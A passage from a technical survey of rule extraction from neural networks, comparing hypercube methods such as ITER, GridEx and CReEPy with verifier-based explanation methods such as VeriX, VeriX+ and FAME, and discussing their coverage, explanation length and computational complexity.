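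Top-down search has changed too, since GridEx, unlike KT, makes one set of cuts and never tries another. The number of boxes would still grow exponentially if GridEx kept them all, since halving each of eleven features twice gives about 4.2 million. But it keeps only boxes that contain training examples, so at any level it can't have more boxes than examples, of which wine quality has about 5,200. Adaptive splitting reduces the number further by leaving unimportant features uncut. GridEx is therefore fast largely because it ignores most of the space, and a method that had to guarantee its rules for every input could not do this.

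### Inputs that no box covers

ITER's boxes can block one another even if the network's output is the same everywhere. Suppose four boxes have grown as follows:

| Box | Range of x1 | Range of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| D | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 |

The boxes leave a square in the middle, where both features are between 0.4 and 0.6. None of them can grow into it, because a strip has to run along the whole side of a box and would overlap a neighbour. Huysmans and colleagues gave such an example and suggested filling the gaps with additional small boxes, or using thinner strips from the start. According to Sabbatini and colleagues, adding boxes works on simple data but can produce a great many tiny boxes on complex data. Using thinner strips makes it more likely that ITER runs out of iterations.

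Running out of iterations is a greater danger when there are many features. A box that stops at 90% of each feature's range covers 81% of the space with two features but only 31% with eleven.

Sabbatini and colleagues report coverage as a share of the volume of the space, so they list the test examples without a prediction separately:

| Task | Space covered, ITER | Test examples missed, ITER | Space covered, GridEx | Test examples missed, GridEx |
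|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Power plant | 91.8% | 9.1% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Airfoil noise | 97.9% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 1.3% |
| Energy efficiency | 83.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Gas turbine | 76.6% | 6.7% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Wine quality | 62.3% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |

The volume that the rules cover is a poor guide to how often they can be used. On the energy task, GridEx's rules cover less than a tenth of the input space but give a prediction for every test example, because real examples cluster in a small part of the space. ITER's rules cover far more of the space but give no prediction for 3.3% of the test examples.

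*Towards a unified model for symbolic knowledge extraction with hypercube-based methods* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2023) calls GridEx "exhaustive by design". GridEx's rules cover every training example, but they don't cover new, unusual inputs that fall in discarded boxes. Rules grown from a limited sample of seeds can have the same gap.

### Borrowing the nearest box

In *Achieving Complete Coverage with Hypercube-Based Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Techniques*, Sabbatini and Calegari (2024) tried several ways to make predictions for inputs that no box covers. The simplest is a default, such as the most common class or the average output. The others use the prediction of a nearby box and differ in how they measure distance.

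Measuring the distance from an uncovered input to the centre of each box takes little computation but favours small boxes. Suppose a large box covers all inputs with x1 from 0 to 0.6, and a small one covers x1 from 0.8 to 1 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6. An input with x1 at 0.65 and x2 at 0.5 is 0.05 from the large box and 0.15 from the small one. But it is 0.35 from the large box's centre and 0.25 from the small one's, so it gets the small box's prediction.

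Sabbatini and Calegari also measure the distance to the corners of a box or to evenly spaced points along its edges. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of features. Five points per edge make 16,384 points for a single box with ten features. None of this is necessary, because there is a short formula for the exact distance from an input to a box:

distance = √( Σ_i max(l_i - x_i, 0, x_i - u_i)² ),

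where l_i and u_i are the lower and upper limits of the box for feature i. With ten features, the sum has only ten terms.

They tested the repairs on rules for a nearest-neighbour classifier of iris flowers and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) for the power-plant data. The iris scores are the share of test examples on which the rules agree with the classifier. The power-plant scores are R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

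| Rules | Test examples covered | Score without repair | Default | Nearest centre | Five points per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, ITER, 3 rules | 93% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Iris, GridEx, 6 rules | 92% | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Iris, GridEx, 3 rules | 92% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Power plant, ITER, 4 rules | 58% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Power plant, ITER, 13 rules | 93% | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

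Using a nearby box extends the rules to every input with almost no loss in the score, while using the default clearly lowers it. The choice of distance measure made little difference, so Sabbatini and Calegari recommend one that needs less computation. The iris results, however, are based on only about half a dozen uncovered flowers. On the power plant data, using a nearby box covered the 42% of test examples that the four rules had missed, but the rules were already poor and did not improve.

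Sabbatini and Calegari argue that the repair leaves readability unchanged because the number of rules stays the same. But the printed ranges no longer show everywhere a rule applies, and the extractor has not checked the network's outputs in the added region. Someone who still has the network could query it there, so the repair is mainly useful if the rules will replace the network.

### Formulas in the boxes, and boxes that follow the data

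Predicting a single number per box works badly if the network's output rises or falls steadily. If the output is 10·x1, four equal boxes with constant predictions are wrong by up to 1.25, but a single rule with that formula describes the whole space. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2022) introduced GridREx, which divides the space as GridEx does but fits a linear formula in each box.

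Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *Untying Black Boxes with Clustering-Based Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, compared the two on six datasets from a European research project. They also tested their own CReEPy, a top-down method that first looks for clusters in the training data and then draws boxes around them, so its cuts need not be equally spaced. CReEPy used linear formulas too. The errors are average differences from the original model:

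| Task | Features | Rules, GridEx | Error, GridEx | Rules, GridREx | Error, GridREx | Rules, CReEPy | Error, CReEPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate, cost | 5 | 5 | 14.6 | 5 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Anticipate, memory | 1 | 5 | 14.7 | 5 | 3.2 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Anticipate, time | 1 | 5 | 15.0 | 4 | 6.6 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Contingency, cost | 5 | 5 | 28.6 | 4 | 24.6 | 4 | 26.8 |
| Contingency, memory | 1 | 4 | 2.3 | 4 | 2.3 | 2 | 2.3 |
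| Contingency, time | 1 | 5 | 3.1 | 5 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.7 |

Formulas reduce the error by more than half on four of the six tasks without adding rules. Each rule becomes harder to read, since with five features its prediction may have five coefficients and a constant. CReEPy's errors are similar to GridREx's, but on three tasks it needs two rules where GridREx needs four or five. This suggests that some of GridREx's rules result from its equal slices rather than from the networks.

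GridEx shows the same weakness on the iris data. To get three rules, it had to cut petal length into 14 slices before merging them. When it cut petal length and petal width into five slices each, it ended up with five rules. ITER also found three rules, and they agreed with the classifier slightly better than GridEx's three did, so growing boxes can still be the better choice on a small problem.

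CReEPy also avoids gaps, by placing its boxes inside one another and putting the rules in order. One of its rule sets for the irises reads:

1. if petal length is between 4.75 and 6.90, then virginica;
2. if petal length is between 2.90 and 6.90, then versicolor;
3. if petal length is between 1.10 and 6.90, then setosa.

The last box surrounds all the training data, and making its rule the default also covers any input outside the box. The first matching rule determines the class, so a flower with a petal length of 5 is classified as virginica even though it meets the conditions of all three rules. The third rule applies only to petals shorter than 2.90, but a reader can't tell this from that rule alone.

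## Rules from a single input, checked exactly

ITER and GridEx describe a whole network from samples, so their rules are not guaranteed to match it. Other researchers keep the guarantee by explaining one input at a time, looking for features of that input that are enough to determine the network's output. For a rejected loan application, they might find that the applicant's income and existing debt lead to rejection whatever the other entries are.

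A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the input's values guarantees the network's answer. It is irreducible if freeing any one of them breaks the guarantee. With true-or-false features, an irreducible set is a maximally general rule that applies to the input. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, computed such sets for small neural networks. Later papers call these sets abductive explanations.

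These methods check each candidate set with a verifier, a program that tries to prove the answer cannot change. Given enough time, an exact verifier either finds a proof or returns a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions but gets a different answer. Thrun's interval test, by contrast, can fail to prove a valid rule.

Exact verifiers often work on networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is always in one of two states. Once the state of every unit is settled, the whole network is linear, and a linear program can look for a counterexample. Twenty hidden units have about a million combinations of states, but a good verifier rules out most of them in groups. Ignatiev and colleagues describe each unit with the constraints

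total = y - s, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and either y = 0 or s = 0,

where y is the unit's output and s takes up the negative part of the total. To test a rule, they add its conditions and the opposite of its conclusion. If the constraints then have no solution, the rule is valid.

### Freeing one feature at a time

The deletion procedure works like Craven and Shavlik's algorithm with a single seed, the chosen input. It frees one feature at a time and fixes it again if the verifier finds that the network's answer could change. With n features, it makes n calls to the verifier and returns an irreducible set of fixed features.

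That set need not be the smallest one. Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a bias of -1.5, so that it is active if x1 is true or if x2 and x3 both are. The input has all three true. If the procedure tries x1 first, it can free x1 because x2 and x3 keep the total at 0.5, but it then has to keep both of them. If it starts with x3, it can free x3 and then x2, keeping only x1. Both sets are irreducible, but the first contains two inputs and the second contains one.

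Deletion also loses generality when features are numbers. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a model takes two integers and outputs 1 if either is above 0. For the input (3, 2), the irreducible sets are "the first integer is 3" and "the second integer is 2". The rule "the first integer is above 0" is also valid and covers far more inputs. Deletion cannot find this rule because it either drops a feature or keeps its exact value. Thrun's method was more flexible here because it widened intervals.

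### Building up from counterexamples

To find a smallest sufficient set, Ignatiev and colleagues start with no features fixed and use the verifier's counterexamples to choose which ones to fix. Each counterexample changes some of the input's features and changes the answer. Any sufficient set has to include at least one of the changed features, since otherwise it would allow the counterexample. The method therefore lists the changed features from each counterexample. In each round, it picks a smallest set that includes at least one feature from every entry on the list, called a minimum hitting set, and uses the verifier to check whether this set is sufficient.

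On the unit with weights 2, 1 and 1, the search might go as follows:

| Round | Features fixed | Features changed by the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x1, x2, x3 |
| 2 | x2 | x1, x3 |
| 3 | x3 | x1, x2 |
| 4 | x1 | none, because x1 is sufficient |

No sufficient set can be smaller than the minimum hitting set, so the first hitting set that passes the test is a smallest sufficient set. The search runs top-down, but it can drop literals as well as add them, because a feature fixed in one round may be free again in the next.

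The number of rounds can be very large. One example is a unit that is active when at least 11 of its 21 inputs are on, given an input with all 21 on. The hitting-set method has to rule out every set of 10 features before it tries a set of 11. A counterexample must turn off at least 11 features, which leaves at most 10 on, so it can rule out at most one set of 10. The method therefore needs 352,716 counterexamples, one for each set of 10. The deletion procedure needs only 21 calls and also returns 11 features, the smallest possible number here, but it doesn't prove that no smaller set exists.

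### How much the smallest set saves

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features. The networks had one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units. A method succeeded on a dataset if it explained every record within 1,800 seconds in total. These are averages per record for half of the datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Kept, deletion | Kept, smallest set | Seconds, deletion | Seconds, smallest set |
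|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Heart disease (Cleve) | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| Spect | 22 | 7.31 | 6.44 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Backache | 32 | 19.28 | not finished | 0.85 | not finished |

Deletion succeeded on all 12 datasets and kept 60.5% of the features on average. The hitting-set method succeeded on nine and kept 52.6%. On those nine, deletion kept about 58%, so searching for a smallest set reduced the share of features kept by less than six percentage points. Ignatiev and colleagues call the hitting-set method's overall advantage questionable.

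Neither method could shorten every explanation. On most of the datasets, at least one record needed all of its features.

An explanation also depends as much on the network as on the record. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks on the voting data and explained how each one classified the same member of Congress. The four explanations were different sets of three to five votes. Each set is correct for its own network, but none is the only reason the member counts as a Republican.

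Images were much harder. The researchers trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. With 784 pixels per image, deletion took about 53 seconds on average and kept 64% of the pixels. The hitting-set method did not finish any image within an hour.

The order of deletion visibly affected the images. When the procedure went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the upper part of the digit and kept the lower part. The result was logically correct but gave no sensible hint of why the image looked like a 1 or a 3. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave a set that Ignatiev and colleagues considered more reasonable.

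### VeriX: small changes only

An explanation that keeps two thirds of an image is not very helpful, so *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) shortens explanations by weakening the guarantee. It uses deletion, but lets each free pixel change by at most ε. With ε at 5%, a free pixel can become slightly lighter or darker but cannot turn from black to white.

The full rule requires every kept pixel to have its exact original value and every free pixel to be within ε of its original value. The method therefore widens the literals for free pixels slightly instead of removing them, and the resulting rule covers only images nearly identical to the original.

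The choice of ε also affects the length of an explanation. For one handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues found that every pixel became free at 1%, so the explanation would contain no pixels. At 5%, some pixels had to stay fixed, and at 100%, many more did. If one method keeps a smaller share of pixels than another, it may therefore simply have allowed smaller changes.

VeriX alters one pixel at a time, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and then tries to free the least influential pixels first. Compared with a random order, this reduced the average explanation from 294 pixels to 181 on handwritten digits, but only from 384 to 357 on traffic signs.

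The same procedure works for numerical predictions if the user sets how far the output may move. Wu and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway from a camera image. The explanations included the painted lines and an empty area near the bottom of the image. The network apparently relies on the absence of a line there as well as on the visible lines. Explanations of digits likewise included black background pixels, since a white stroke in the wrong place could turn a 2 into a 0.

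### Fewer calls and a better order

Most pixels in these explanations end up free, so testing them one by one wastes verifier calls. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which tests pixels in batches, starting by trying to free half of them at once. If the verifier proves that the answer can't change, the whole batch stays free. Otherwise, VeriX+ splits the batch and tests the parts.

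Testing 1,024 pixels one at a time takes 1,024 calls. Testing them in batches takes two calls if every pixel can be freed, but 1,535 if none can. Both methods give the same result because they free the pixels in the same order.

VeriX+ also checks pixels in a better order. It calculates how low the network's output for the predicted class could fall if a single pixel varied within ε, and starts with the pixels that can lower it least. When it has to compare the predicted class with other classes, it checks the most likely alternative first, because that comparison is most likely to produce a counterexample.

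Wu and colleagues compared VeriX+ with the original VeriX on three image collections. In the table, the "dense" networks connect every unit to all units in the layer before, and the figures are averages over the first 100 test images, without those for which every pixel can be free:

| Network | Pixels | Kept, VeriX | Kept, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dense | 784 | 187 | 180 | 92 | 28 |
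| Digits, convolutional | 784 | 106 | 101 | 439 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, dense | 1,024 | 529 | 334 | 615 | 150 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 1,024 | 569 | 356 | 1,898 | 251 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10), dense | 1,024 | 589 | 466 | 438 | 239 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10), convolutional | 1,024 | 665 | 554 | 1,617 | 371 |

The time fell on every network, by 45% to 90%. The explanations became much shorter on traffic signs but hardly changed on digits, where Wu and colleagues suspect they were already close to the smallest possible. Even after these improvements, an explanation for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network keeps 54% of the pixels, although the other pixels are allowed to change by only 1%.

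They also tried QuickXplain, an older algorithm that divides the features differently and can find a smaller set. With the better order, its sets were less than one pixel smaller on average, and it took 13% to 33% longer.

A long explanation is a sign that the network's answer may be wrong. On the dense digit network, explanations of correct answers kept 177 pixels on average, whereas those of wrong answers kept 399. Training the network to resist misleading changes shortened the explanations of correct answers to 128 pixels.

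### Approximate proofs for larger networks

The networks in these experiments are small. The digit network that VeriX explained in most detail has two hidden layers of ten units each. With ε at 3%, an average explanation took 161 seconds for a simple dense digit network, 83 minutes for a convolutional one, and 3.6 hours for a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs.

An inexact verifier is faster because it calculates bounds on the outputs instead of searching for a counterexample. If the bounds are too loose to prove that a feature can be free, the method keeps the feature, so the explanation remains sufficient but may no longer be irreducible. On digits, an inexact verifier reduced VeriX's time from 175 to 106 seconds but raised the number of kept pixels from 181 to 331. It also allowed VeriX to handle a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU units, though each explanation took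 almost two and a half hours.

More recent methods aim for most of the speed with shorter explanations. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) first explains a reduced version of the network, made by merging units that behave alike near the input and keeping track of the error this introduces. For example, ten logistic units whose outputs all lie between 0.98 and 1 can become one unit with a combined output between 9.8 and 10. The reduced network returns a range for each class instead of a single number. If the lowest value for the predicted class is above the highest value for every other class, the original network must predict the same class.

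In a small example from their paper, fixing two of the three features keeps the predicted class's output between 46 and 55 and its rival's between 15 and 22. The ranges are 24 apart, so even a fairly rough reduced network could prove that the prediction stays the same.

A set of features may be sufficient for the original network even when checking the reduced network can't show this. The method therefore enlarges the network step by step and tries to free more features each time. Every intermediate explanation is valid, so a user can stop early, and the last one is irreducible for the original network. Bassan and colleagues report that it produces much smaller explanations in much less time than earlier verifier-based methods.

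*FAME* speeds up the process by freeing many features at once. This is difficult because features that pass separate tests cannot always be freed together, as RULENEG's invalid rule for the example unit showed.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how much each feature could help a rival class, then frees as many features as possible while the sum of their limits stays within the predicted class's lead. For the input that misled RULENEG, with x1 to x4 true and x5 false, the lead is 5. The method can free x4, whose limit is 0, and one of x2, x3 and x5, whose limits are 4 each. Freeing another feature would exceed the lead. The remaining three features form one of the unit's maximally general rules. A network with ten classes has nine rivals, and the sum must stay within the predicted class's lead over each of them, so choosing the best set of features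 becomes a separate problem.

The limits are exact for a single unit but can be far too high for a deep network. If they are too high to rule out a rival winning before any feature is free, the method cannot free anything. FAME therefore calculates the limits for a narrower range of changes and recalculates them as it frees more features. It then tests the remaining features one by one. Finally, it looks for counterexamples that show which features are necessary, and it can run VeriX+ on the rest.

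Boumazouza and colleagues report shorter explanations and running times than VeriX+ on medium and large networks. They also claim the first formal explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a much deeper image network, on CIFAR-10. Without the final phase, "minimal" means only that FAME's own bounds cannot justify freeing another feature.

### Anchors: sampling in place of proof

Anchors starts from the empty rule and tests its candidates on random samples, so it needs no verifier and the number of hidden units matters little. For images, it uses whole segments as features instead of single pixels.

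In the VeriX experiments, Anchors took 13 seconds per digit and 26 seconds per traffic sign, compared with 175 and 854 seconds for VeriX. Its explanations were longer, at 495 and 558 pixels. Wu and colleagues then kept each anchor's pixels and replaced the rest of the image with parts of other images. They counted how many of 100 anchors per collection still guaranteed the answer:

| Replacements tried per anchor | Digits | Traffic signs |
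|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

These figures show that anchors are not proofs, but they don't show that Anchors fails to meet its own standard. A rule with 95% precision, the level Ribeiro and colleagues require in their examples, would hold for all of ten random replacements about 60% of the time and for all of a hundred less than 1% of the time. Even a rule with 99.9% precision would hold for all of 1,000 replacements only 37% of the time.

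Wu and colleagues list VeriX as 100% robust in the same comparison, but its guarantee covers only changes of at most 5% per pixel on digits and 0.5% on traffic signs. It does not cover images with a completely different background, for which the anchors had to hold.

### How hard the problems are

For a single unit, checking a rule takes one sum. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking a rule is co-NP-complete for a network with hidden layers. One counterexample shows that a rule is invalid, and running the network on that input takes little time. If the rule is valid, every known method may need a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network to confirm it. Researchers also call verification NP-complete, which is the same result stated for finding a counterexample.

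Wurm's proof for ReLU networks encodes 3SAT problems as networks. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three literals to be true. Wurm's network has one input per variable and one unit per clause, and its output reaches 1 only if all the clauses hold. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is then valid exactly when no assignment satisfies all the clauses. The rule's condition is a simple box, so the difficulty comes entirely from the network.

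His proof for Boolean networks, which consist of threshold units with true-or-false inputs, works differently. It allows any logical formula as a rule's condition and pairs it with a conclusion that is never true, so the rule holds only if no input meets the condition, whatever the network does. This shows that complicated conditions are hard to check, but it doesn't establish the same for conjunctive rules. Those are also hard to check because a Boolean network can compute any logical formula. Checking whether the empty rule is valid therefore means checking whether a formula is always true, a standard co-NP-complete problem.

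Finding an irreducible set for one input takes n such checks. Finding a smallest set is harder, except for a single unit. For a single unit, fixing a feature at a favourable value raises the worst-case total by the size of its weight, and fixing it at an unfavourable value changes nothing. Fixing the favourable features in decreasing order of weight size until the worst-case total is above 0 therefore gives a smallest set without any search.

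Ignatiev and colleagues cite a proof that finding a shortest prime implicant of a general logical formula is hard for Σ2P, a class of problems believed to be harder than NP. This also applies to Boolean networks with hidden layers, since they can compute any formula. A solver must find a set of features of the required size that guarantees the answer for all values of the other features. Even with an instant verifier, every known method would need exponentially many queries in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues also cite Barceló and others (2020) on how much computation it takes to explain large networks.

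Zhou (2004) reports in *Rule Extraction* that Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning them directly from the data. Training a network first therefore does not avoid the difficulty. A complete set of conjunctive rules can be exponentially long even for a single unit, as with the 21-input unit. For networks with hidden layers, finding the smallest complete set is at least as hard as checking a rule, because the smallest set for a class is the single empty rule exactly when the network always predicts that class.

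| Problem | Single threshold unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Check one conjunctive rule | one sum | co-NP-complete |
| Irreducible set for one input | n sums | n verifier calls |
| Smallest set for one input | sort the weights | Σ2P-hard |
| Smallest complete rule set | can be exponentially long | at least as hard as checking a rule |

These are all worst-case results, and many real checks finish in a fraction of a second. They still explain why the two kinds of extractor use their time so differently. A unit-by-unit search such as KT can run 1.4 million tests on the 21-input unit because each test is only a sum. A verifier took 0.48 seconds per check on VeriX's convolutional digit network, so 1.4 million checks would take almost eight days. Methods that verify the whole network therefore need procedures with few tests, such as deletion, but their guarantees apply to the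 network itself and do not depend on treating hidden units as switches.

### Why the explanations do not add up

Explaining enough inputs can in principle describe the whole network if the features are true-or-false and there is no limit on how free features may change, because each explanation is then a valid rule. In *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021), being a prime implicant is a property of the whole classifier, and an explanation is a prime implicant that is also true of the instance.

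But each rule covers few inputs. A rule that fixes five of 16 votes applies to one in 32 possible voting records. The digit explanations that keep 64% of the 784 pixels fix about 500 pixels at exact values, so hardly any other image will meet the conditions. VeriX's explanations keep fewer pixels but also restrict all the others, and explanations for two similar images don't cover the images in between.

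Combining explanations by keeping only their common features does not produce a rule. All three rules for the example unit include x1, but x1 alone does not guarantee that the unit is active. Features that appear in many explanations may well be important, though.

It is hard to tell whether a list of valid rules is complete. Wurm calls a set of rules exhaustive if it leaves only one possible output for every input, and proves that checking this is co-NP-hard. He also proves that if the rules set separate conditions on the input and the output, as M-of-N rules do, no finite set can be exhaustive for a ReLU network unless the network's output never changes. If the output rises gradually across some region, another network could produce slightly different values there without breaking any of the rules.

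Wurm's result concerns exact numerical outputs. A network that only chooses between classes can have a complete finite list of rules, provided its boundaries run along the sides of the boxes. The result also doesn't cover GridREx's rules, because a formula such as "predict 10·x1" calculates the output directly from the input.
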